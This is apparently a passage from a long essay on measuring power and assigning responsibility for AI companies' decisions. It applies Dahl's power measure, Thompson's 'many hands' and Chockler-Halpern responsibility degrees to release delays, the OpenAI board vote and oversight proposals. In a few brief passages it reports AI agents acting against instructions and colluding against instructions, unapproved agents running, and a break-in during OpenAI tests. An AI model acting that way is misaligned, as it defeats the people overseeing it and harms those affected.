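Here p₁ is the probability that B acts if A intervenes, and p₂ is the probability that B acts if A does not. M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. In one of his examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. Asking him politely leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. Threatening to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise have stayed home, goes swimming.

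Suppose an adviser wants an AI company to delay a release. The chance of a delay is 20% without her and 30% if she argues for one. Her influence is the difference, ten percentage points. Over 100 such decisions, the company would delay 30 times on average instead of 20.

So even when she recommends a delay and gets it, the chance that she made the difference is only one in three, assuming that her recommendation never makes the company decide against a delay. In the other 70 cases she seems to have no influence, though she raised the chance of a delay just as much. An adviser who raised the chance from 0% to 10% would have the same M, but would deserve the credit for every delay that followed. Reporting both probabilities is therefore better than reporting only the difference.

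The figure also applies to only one kind of decision. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no sensible way to say whether he or the police had more power. Likewise, the adviser's ten points of influence over release dates don't measure the adviser's influence over hiring.

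### Where the numbers could come from

Estimating p₂ is difficult because a company either hears the advice or doesn't, so an investigator can observe only one of the two outcomes. The investigator has to use records, similar cases and interviews to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Dated records can rule out many claims of influence. Dahl insists that influence must come before the response. In his example, a corporation's president announces policies that the top officials always obey, but an investigation finds that the head of sales suggested every one of them. In an AI company, if a schedule from March already shows the later release date, advice that arrived in April did not cause it. Forecasts would be even more useful. The company could ask everyone at a release meeting to estimate the chance of a delay, once before the adviser speaks and once after.

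Comparisons between cases need more data than any AI company has. Suppose the company consulted the adviser on 20 releases and delayed six, and did not consult her on another 20 and delayed four. The delay rates are 30% and 20%, but the difference is only two releases, which could easily be chance. The company would need roughly 150 releases in each group before a ten-point difference was unlikely to be chance. It may also consult her mainly about models it is already worried about, which it would delay more often anyway.

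Even public votes can be misleading about who has influence. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how much more likely the Senate was to pass a measure when each of them supported it. Nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so the researchers had to use the votes themselves. Dahl saw that this created a "problem of the chameleon", in which a senator who always guessed the winning side and joined it would look extremely powerful. Similarly, someone who is always on the winning side when an AI company meets to discuss a release may be persuasive, or may just be good at predicting what the chief executive will decide.

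Interviews can fill some of the gaps if the investigator asks each participant separately what they had expected before the advice came. People's memories tend to shift once they know the result, so the answers will vary. The investigator might realistically find that the chance of a delay without the adviser was between 15% and 28%. If it was 30% with her, she raised it by 2 to 15 percentage points.

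### Two objections to the measure

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl and his allies had recognized only one of the two ways people exercise power. Powerful people also keep issues off the agenda, so that only issues that are safe for them come up for decision.

An AI company could do this without anyone giving an order. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. An employee who has read this and is drafting options for the next training run might offer a delay of four or eight weeks and leave out an indefinite stop. Anyone who later reconstructed the decision would find that nobody had proposed a stop or been overruled on one.

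Critics usually reply that such power is very hard to observe. The employee may have left out the option because of Amodei's opinion, or because they themselves thought it was a bad idea. Debnam argues in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a general bias in how an institution works, and that their approach does not help with research.

That is a fair warning, but agenda-setting sometimes leaves traces. If the first draft of a paper listed stopping as an option and the last draft did not, the investigator can ask who removed it and why. Staff can also say what they considered proposing and why they did not bother. Dahl's subtraction still works if "B acts" means that the drafting team lists stopping as an option.

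Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that power can shape what people want, so that they never form an objection. Coxon described something like this to TIME after he left Anthropic, as quoted in Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He recalled an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people had accepted the race and tried to do their own work safely, even if they thought it might well end in disaster. If leaders created that mood by talking constantly about rivals, they would rarely need to overrule anyone.

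But the mood may have other explanations. Staff may have looked at the competition and reached the same conclusion as their leaders, and people who disagreed may never have applied for a job. Bengio admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he doesn't blame an employer for that.

A claim that staff really want something other than what they say they want is hard to disprove, like the claim about hidden leaders that Dahl criticized in 1958. Someone could test the claim about staff by surveying recruits about their views before they join and again a year later, and doing the same with similar researchers who take university posts.

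### Mistakes in giving credit

The most common mistake is to treat presence as influence. Attending a meeting gives someone the opportunity to change a decision, but an investigator still has to find something that changed after they spoke. Timing can also mislead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. That timing doesn't show that the essay prompted the proposal, because two executives are unlikely to have settled a policy like that in an afternoon. They probably either already planned to publish it or knew his essay was coming.

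People also get credit for advising a company to do what it would have done anyway. *Power and Luck* explains the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between "luck", the chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness", the increase in that chance if you try. The invented adviser gets her way 30% of the time, but 20 points of that are luck, so her decisiveness is 10 points.

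The two can be hard to separate, as a case from 2026 shows. That July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter (discussed in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the industry to be able to slow development if it had to. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and by early September both had paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

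But both companies had just found their AI agents acting against instructions in the real world, which would be a reason to pause with or without a letter. OpenAI halted training again after another incident in September, when there was no new letter. The July letter may have made the pauses easier to announce or somewhat longer, but the public evidence does not support giving it most of the credit.

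Anticipation leads to the opposite mistake of missing existing influence. Suppose a company's safety officer has not refused a proposal in two years. She may approve whatever she is given, or teams may know her standards so well that they drop bad proposals before she sees them. Watching her in meetings won't show which is true, because any influence of the second kind would come from what teams expect her to do. It would help to find out what teams submitted while she was on leave, or after a more lenient officer replaced her.

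The hardest cases have several sufficient causes. Suppose a security chief, a safety committee and a cloud provider all object to a release, and any one of them could block it. The probability of a block is 100% with or without the security chief, because the other two would still block it, so her M is 0. The same is true of the committee and the provider. By this measure none of them has any influence, although the company would have released the model if none of them had objected.

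One solution is to measure their influence together. If all three object, the chance of a block is 100%, and if none do, it is zero, so their joint influence is 1. To divide the credit, one can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which they could object. There are six orders, and in each one the first objection is enough to block. Each party comes first in two of the six, so each gets a third of the credit. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not mean that the block would have been a third less likely without the security chief.

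The estimate also depends on when it is made. Suppose that on Monday nobody knew what the committee and the provider would do, and each had an independent 50% chance of objecting. There was a 75% chance that at least one of them would object, so the security chief's objection raised the chance of at least one objection by 25 percentage points, to 100%. By Friday both had objected, so the estimated effect of hers fell to zero. She still had good reason to object on Monday, even though her objection turned out not to be needed.

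### The decision and what came of it

Someone can change a decision completely and still have little effect on the world. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in September Amodei's call for a slowdown won support from the heads of rival companies, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Anthropic's training delay is a better case to measure because someone has tried to quantify its effect. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress by January was not good enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety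 concerns*.

Dates again narrow down who could have influenced the decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. That was too late for the report's publication to have caused the decision, but METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, and what its staff said there in private could have caused it.

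The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. He compares it with two waiting periods during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

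| Measure | Assumption | Median modelled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | It stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

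Two to three days is only about 5–7% of six weeks. The assumption that other research continues probably explains much of the gap, since researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when the run starts in January. Progress also comes from outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on pretraining, he acknowledged that they would miss advances made elsewhere.

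Amodei grants that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. He calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are partly measuring different things. A six-week delay can erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous model.

The modelled figure depends on a forecast that others dispute. The AI Futures Project thinks full automation of AI research is more likely than not in 2027, while Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance a little under 50%. A count of days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws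 in its internal systems. If that work prevents a theft of the model, it could matter far more than three days.

A more basic doubt is whether the delay changed anything at Anthropic. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on post-training as usual. If so, the gap would have happened anyway, and the decision made no difference even inside the company. Tech Trenches still believes that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to check the old schedule.

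### Inside or outside

People who worry about AI disagree about whether they can do more good inside a frontier company or outside one. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, concludes in its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that it depends on the job. It thinks that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, but that some in safety research, security and governance could be among the best ways to reduce the danger. Insiders get stronger models, more computing power and more information than they would elsewhere.

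According to the review, wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. The review doesn't claim that employees will win arguments. Its case is mostly about outcomes, such as a safety method that works and that other companies copy.

80,000 Hours bases this partly on three surveys of people it considers experts. Like Hunter's interviews in Atlanta, the surveys collect informed opinions about influence and cannot show what would have happened without the people concerned. 80,000 Hours also points out that Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones over the following year. Its later page *What should you do next?* lists three cases from OpenAI. In one, current staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. In the other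 two, Jade Leung left for the UK AI Security Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found the AI Futures Project. These two cases support working inside for a while and then using the experience elsewhere.

There is better evidence that insiders can affect a particular release. Hvylya, relaying a TIME investigation, reports that an Anthropic team got test results suggesting that a new version of Claude might help terrorists make biological weapons. The team spent hours on the results and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held back the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for ten days. An outsider without access to the unreleased model could not have done this.

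Bengio told people at these companies in October that if they truly prioritise safety, it is time to leave. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their efforts are not slowing the race enough, citing neglected safety research and agents that colluded against instructions. He also has a stake in whether they leave, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI that wants to hire them.

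His evidence shows that companies with safety staff still behave dangerously, but not how they would behave without those staff, which is the p₂ in Dahl's subtraction. They might be just as reckless, or much more so. The story of the ten-day hold has a similar gap, because another competent team in the same job would probably have run the same tests. The story is good evidence that the job has influence, but weaker evidence about the influence of any one person who holds it.

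The difference a person makes by taking a job therefore depends heavily on who would otherwise have taken it. Suppose a tester raises the chance of a justified delay from 20% to 30% at each of a company's four releases a year, and the next-best candidate would have raised it to 27%. By taking the job, the tester adds three percentage points at each release, or 0.12 expected delays a year. If the same person could work for an outside evaluator and add one point at each of 20 releases by five companies, that would add 0.2 delays a year, so the outside job would be better. But if the next-best candidate for the inside job would have raised the chance to only 22%, taking that job would add 0.32 delays a year, making it the better choice.

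These numbers are all invented, and neither 80,000 Hours nor Bengio offers real ones. 80,000 Hours thinks replacement is usually too hard to model, though it suspects that the person a company hires does the job noticeably better than the runner-up would. Bengio is also asking many people to leave at once, and the OpenAI staff's threat to quit in 2023 showed that leaving together can have far more effect than leaving one at a time.

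Good safety work can also make the outcome worse. 80,000 Hours says that training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models follow people's wishes, arguably sped up the whole field. Amodei argues that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but replies that Anthropic being at the front also makes its rivals race harder.

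The choice between working inside an AI company and working outside one is less stark than it was. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was moving to METR because he doubted that governments would restrain AI unless people outside the companies could see what was happening. A month later METR's team moved into Anthropic, so a few outsiders now have much of an insider's access.

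On who influences a single release, the evidence favours insiders whose test results the leaders rely on. Neither side has much evidence about the pace of the whole industry. Someone with a job offer can ask the team which decisions its work has changed, what happened after the last person left, and who will get the job if they turn it down. They can learn more about their own case this way than from either 80,000 Hours or Bengio.

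## Assigning responsibility when no one decides alone

A tester can make almost no difference to an AI release and still be partly responsible for it. If the next-best candidate would have signed the same report, the tester had almost no influence. But it would be strange to excuse the tester for approving a dangerous model just because someone else would have approved it too, so responsibility needs a different test from Dahl's subtraction.

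Responsibility is also easy to pass on. After a harmful release, the engineers can say that testers checked their work, the testers can say that they only wrote a report, and the leaders can say that they relied on the report, and all of them would be telling the truth. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He was writing about governments, but any large organisation has the same difficulty.

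### Blaming only the leader, or only the company

When no one decides alone, people often hold the person at the top responsible for everything. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson repeats his objection that this has become a ritual. A leader "takes responsibility", usually suffers little for it, and everyone stops looking for the others involved. A chief executive who says "this was my fault" after an AI incident, and keeps the job, may be protecting someone who ignored a warning.

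Others blame only the organisation. On that view, either all its members are equally at fault or none are, whatever each of them did. Individuals also end up paying the fine and making the repairs, so someone still has to decide who should do what. Thompson does not object to suing or fining a company. But even if California's case against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face succeeds, people will still need to know who let the tests continue.

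Under Thompson's own test, a person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he uses these conditions to examine the excuses that officials commonly give, three of which are familiar from the AI industry.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails as an excuse because everyone involved can say it. If OpenAI and a rival could each be excused by the other's plans, nobody would be responsible for what they both built. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same. This shows only that a company can't disown what it went on to do, not that it ought to stop, since stopping might achieve little. The claim that someone else would have done *worse* is different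 and needs evidence about how that person or company would have behaved.

Not knowing is an excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake, but should expect the kinds that are common in organisations. OpenAI's leaders apparently did not hear about the odd network traffic in May 2026. It is harder to say whether they should have expected that engineers might not understand a warning and so fail to pass it on.

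"I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were bad. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses how to respond to the storm. Likewise, competition can excuse a chief executive for staying in the AI race without excusing everything they do in it. Even a chief executive who can't slow the industry down still decides how long to test a model and how much computing power the safety staff get.

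Responsibility also comes in degrees, and people keep it for what they did in earlier jobs. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's essays, gives the example of Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis. Thompson did not blame Beame much for the measures he took as mayor, but did blame him for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and controller. Similarly, an AI executive who inherits a rushed release might deserve sympathy, unless they signed the computing contracts that caused the rush.

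### Naming people after a disaster

Investigators have their own reasons for leaving names out. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals because, as one of its chairmen later explained, a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Its report instead described general faults such as a "failure of imagination". Thompson complains that a reader can't tell from this who failed to share which information, or which job to redesign as a result. The chairman may have been right about the politics, but leaving names out weakened the recommendations.

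Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Nobody can answer alone for "the harm from the oil spill", but it may be possible to find the person who skipped a safety check on the well. In the OpenAI case, it is better to ask who saw the traffic in May, whom they told, and who could have paused the tests than to ask who caused the break-in, because the narrower questions might have short answers.

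Even a thorough investigation may not assign blame for all the harm. Thompson thinks that a large disaster can cause more harm than one could fairly blame on the individuals, even after adding up all their faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson's practical answer does not depend on who is right. He would appoint specific people to oversee how the organisation works and fix its faults, so that they can be blamed next time if they left those faults unfixed.

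Those overseers need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that the two conflict. The people who know most about an organisation have usually worked there for years and have friends there. The METR employees now working inside Anthropic will presumably face the same problem.

### Measuring a share of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how many other things would have to change before one person's action became decisive:

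degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + N)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed. If the action was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. One voter switching sides would not change the result. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter could reverse the result alone. Here N is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, N would be 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each would have a degree of 1. The five losing voters would have a degree of 0.

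These numbers are not shares of a whole. The six winners' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. The measure does solve the problem of the security chief, the committee and the cloud provider, each of whom scored zero on Dahl's measure. Two of their objections would have to disappear before the third became decisive, so each party's degree is 1/3. This happens to match the Shapley value, but the two measures differ in the 11–0 vote, where each voter's degree is 1/6 and the Shapley value is 1/11.

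### The four directors who dismissed Altman

When four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, their degrees of responsibility depended on the voting rule. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), removing a director in writing required at least four of the six votes. The removal would have failed if any of the four had refused to sign, so each had a degree of responsibility of 1.

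At a meeting, by contrast, four directors would have made a quorum, and a majority of those present could have decided. If only those four had attended, three votes would have been enough, so no single director's vote could have changed the outcome unless another director had also switched.

| Vote | Votes needed | Fewest other changes (N) | Degree for each person in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 |
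| 6–5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Four of six OpenAI directors, in writing | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The same four, alone at a meeting | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

At such a meeting, each director would have had a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for voting yes but 1 for attending, because the remaining three would not have been a quorum. Anyone using the measure therefore has to specify which action they mean.

The written route seems more likely, because a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman, and the others kept the plan from him. Removing him as chief executive was a separate step, which the board could take in writing only if every director agreed. Once Altman and Greg Brockman were no longer directors, the remaining four could do this, but again only if all of them signed. The public record does not show which route they took, however, and the bylaws may have been different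 by then. These bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that the board had eight by 2019, so OpenAI changed at least part of them before 2023.

Giving all four directors a degree of responsibility of 1 doesn't reflect how much their roles differed. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the memo against Altman, gets the same number as a director who only found it convincing. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. They point out that President Truman was certainly among those responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging him morally would also require knowing what else he could have done. To judge the OpenAI directors, one would want to know whether they could have warned Altman, published their evidence or waited.

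A person's degree of responsibility also changes with the outcome. Suppose the staff's letter demanding Altman's return had 700 signatures and would have worked with 400. Three hundred people would have had to withdraw before one signature became decisive, so each signatory's degree of responsibility for his return would be 1/301. Nobody knows the real threshold, and a senior researcher's signature probably counted for more than most.

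People take account of that kind of difference when they judge responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, found that people consider how important someone seemed to the outcome beforehand, as well as how close that person came to being decisive. Some philosophers reject dividing responsibility into fractions. *Who Is Responsible* sets out the view that if a million people knowingly kill someone together, each by dropping a grain of sand, each is fully guilty of murder. Otherwise, the argument goes, the murder would go unaccounted for. On that view, the 1/301 might describe how the letter worked, but it would not reduce anyone's responsibility.

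Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The same could happen if ten teams each approved a batch of training tasks, knowing that one batch probably had a serious flaw but not which. Only one team would have caused the resulting fault, but all ten would have knowingly taken the same risk.

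### What "Who Can Say No?" proposes

Both Thompson and the formula look back at decisions that somebody has already made. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed arrangements that would make responsibility clear in advance. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside it can refuse a decision, and who must answer for approving one?
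2. Who checks its decisions from outside, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will it do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to check?

An answer must name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a way to stop the work that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything may say so. They think the most useful number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because the number of stops could reflect either good supervision or poor work beforehand.

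OpenAI could already supply most of this for one rule, its 30-minute limit for dismissing a security alert. The rule has a number and an adoption date, August 2026. Staff have since stopped a training run, though no one has reported that an independent observer was present. Outsiders still don't know the name of the person responsible for the rule.

The proposal has three main parts. The first is a written record of every important decision, made before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still undo the decision. The company would later add what happened. The public would see a summary naming the decision's owner, but only an outside supervisor would see the names of those who objected. Each AI agent would also need an owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.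 In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the survey rough, and the company profits from concern about such agents.

The second part is the supervisor, a team that would work inside each laboratory and be paid from a pooled fund. Unlike the evaluators who moved into Anthropic this autumn, this team could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

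For the third part, each company would publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one. For example, by the time METR published its review of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, about 50 organisations were already using the more powerful Mythos Preview. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim that checking must be faster than building, or that any particular ratio between the two is safe.

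The proposal is limited to publication for now. A company could name its decision owners and publish the two times as early as next week, without waiting for its rivals. The supervisor's power to stop would come later, first by contract and eventually by law.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

Rosenbacke and colleagues list ways their own measures could fail, and most of them apply to this opening step. A company that keeps its own clocks can start the building clock late. It can record an objection after the decision and make it look as if someone had considered it. It can also name an owner whom nobody has the power to correct or dismiss, in which case, they write, "the name is decoration". They expect every laboratory to express support and most to publish something fluent that nobody can check. They reply that any reader can reject an answer that lacks one of the four items. That would expose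 the vaguest answers, but a false start date would go unnoticed until an outsider could check the logs. The supervisor is therefore more important to the scheme than its place in the order of steps suggests.

A named owner may also become a scapegoat. A company could pick someone junior, or someone about to leave, and let them take the blame for a decision that dozens of people shaped. The proposal requires an owner senior enough to be credibly responsible for the decision, and a record of everyone else's part in it. These requirements would probably protect a junior manager, but they may do less for a senior one, because newspapers will report the owner's name and leave out what the record shows about everyone else.

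AI agents also make responsibility harder to assign. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) points out that a manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster has chosen the goal but left the system to make every judgement about how to reach it. The manager is nominally responsible for the result, but may have done no reasoning that anyone can examine.

The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. When a review judges people by results, they avoid risky cases, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how someone decided rather than the outcome. But that rewards people for producing good paperwork. Dobel similarly complains that strict lines of command in government produce timid officials who hide behind rules.

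In an AI company, the easiest decision to defend will not always be the cautious one. An executive who releases a model after the usual tests, a month after two rivals released something similar, has a written record that supports the decision. An executive who holds the model back because of a tester's hunch has little on record to justify the delay and must explain the lost revenue. Counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them would help a little, though staff could inflate the count by proposing something absurd and then backing down.

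### How the launch poll failed Challenger

Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty precedents, from football referees to the jury that tests the Royal Mint's coins. The one closest to a release meeting is NASA's launch poll. Shortly before lift-off, the launch director asks each station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go". A single "no-go" holds the launch, and the person who says it doesn't have to win an argument or outrank anyone. The poll works well enough that launch teams regularly stop countdowns over a sensor reading or a patch of cloud.

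The space shuttle Challenger broke apart during its launch on 28 January 1986. On a call with NASA the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold that forecasters expected. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA officials said the evidence did not support this. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. The vice president of engineering had backed his engineers until then, but he changed his mind after a fellow manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the approval, another manager signed it.

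The next morning, everyone polled answered "go". Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' first recommendation.

The rule that one "no" is enough was never broken, but the "no" didn't reach the people taking the poll because Thiokol had turned it into a "yes" overnight. The representative's refusal to sign wasn't a veto either, since someone else could sign instead. An AI company that copied the launch poll would have to decide who gets asked, and whether a manager may answer for a team that disagrees. At OpenAI in May 2026, a poll of department heads would probably have come back all "go", because the engineers who had seen the strange traffic would not have been in the room. A written record of the original objection, which managers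 can answer but not replace, deals with this problem better than a poll does.

Bank supervision can fail even when the people with authority know about the problem. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers against the bank, but never the strongest. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend, and UBS took it over. FINMA then asked for more powers, including a rule making named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank. FINMA already had the power to stop the bank and still wanted named managers to be answerable, which supports having both.

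People who want to start supervising AI companies without a law can also take some encouragement from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion harmed a bank because it needed the others to settle its payments. An AI company doesn't need its rivals in that way, so a voluntary supervisor would need another source of leverage, perhaps customers, insurers or cloud providers.

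### One controller or several

All these arrangements spread control among more people, but there is also a case for giving it to one person. One person can stop a model immediately, and could halt a profitable project out of fear for their own life, which a committee might never agree to do. Everyone also knows afterwards who made the decision. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, can't plausibly say that Meta's shareholders forced him to do something. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* notes that even the most democratic governments run on hierarchical organisations, so a chain of command is not in itself a sign of unaccountable power.

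A single controller might equally be reckless or cautious. The possible harm from a reckless one is greater than the possible good from a cautious one, because a reckless leader can release a dangerous model without anyone else's help, while a cautious leader can't make the other companies wait.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reviewer at a company wrongly approves 20% of bad releases and wrongly refuses 20% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

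| Who must approve | Bad releases that go ahead | Good releases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Giving all three reviewers a veto stops nearly every bad release and almost half of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to allow a bad release than to block a good one. It would make no sense for a minor update, but it could be justified for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The vetoes also help less if the reviewers all read the same summary, because they are then more likely to make the same mistakes. If they always make the same mistakes, three reviewers catch no more bad releases than one.

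Spreading control across companies has the opposite effect, because any one of them can release a model on its own. If five companies could each build a dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. People who want "more hands" on AI should therefore say whether they mean more people who can stop a release or more people who can release a model.

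Stopping something already running calls for fewer people than starting it. Toyota lets any worker on the line pull a cord that stops the factory, and forbids punishing anyone for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. A mistaken stop would then delay work by hours rather than months, and no single person could shut down a company's work for good.

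Who counts towards a vote can matter as much as how many votes it takes. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes two thirds of the directors who are not employees, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. With nine such directors, six would have to agree, and any four could block a dismissal. Spreading the power to dismiss across more people leaves the chief executive with more power. But the 2023 board had only three directors who didn't work for OpenAI, so under the new rule two of them could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote.
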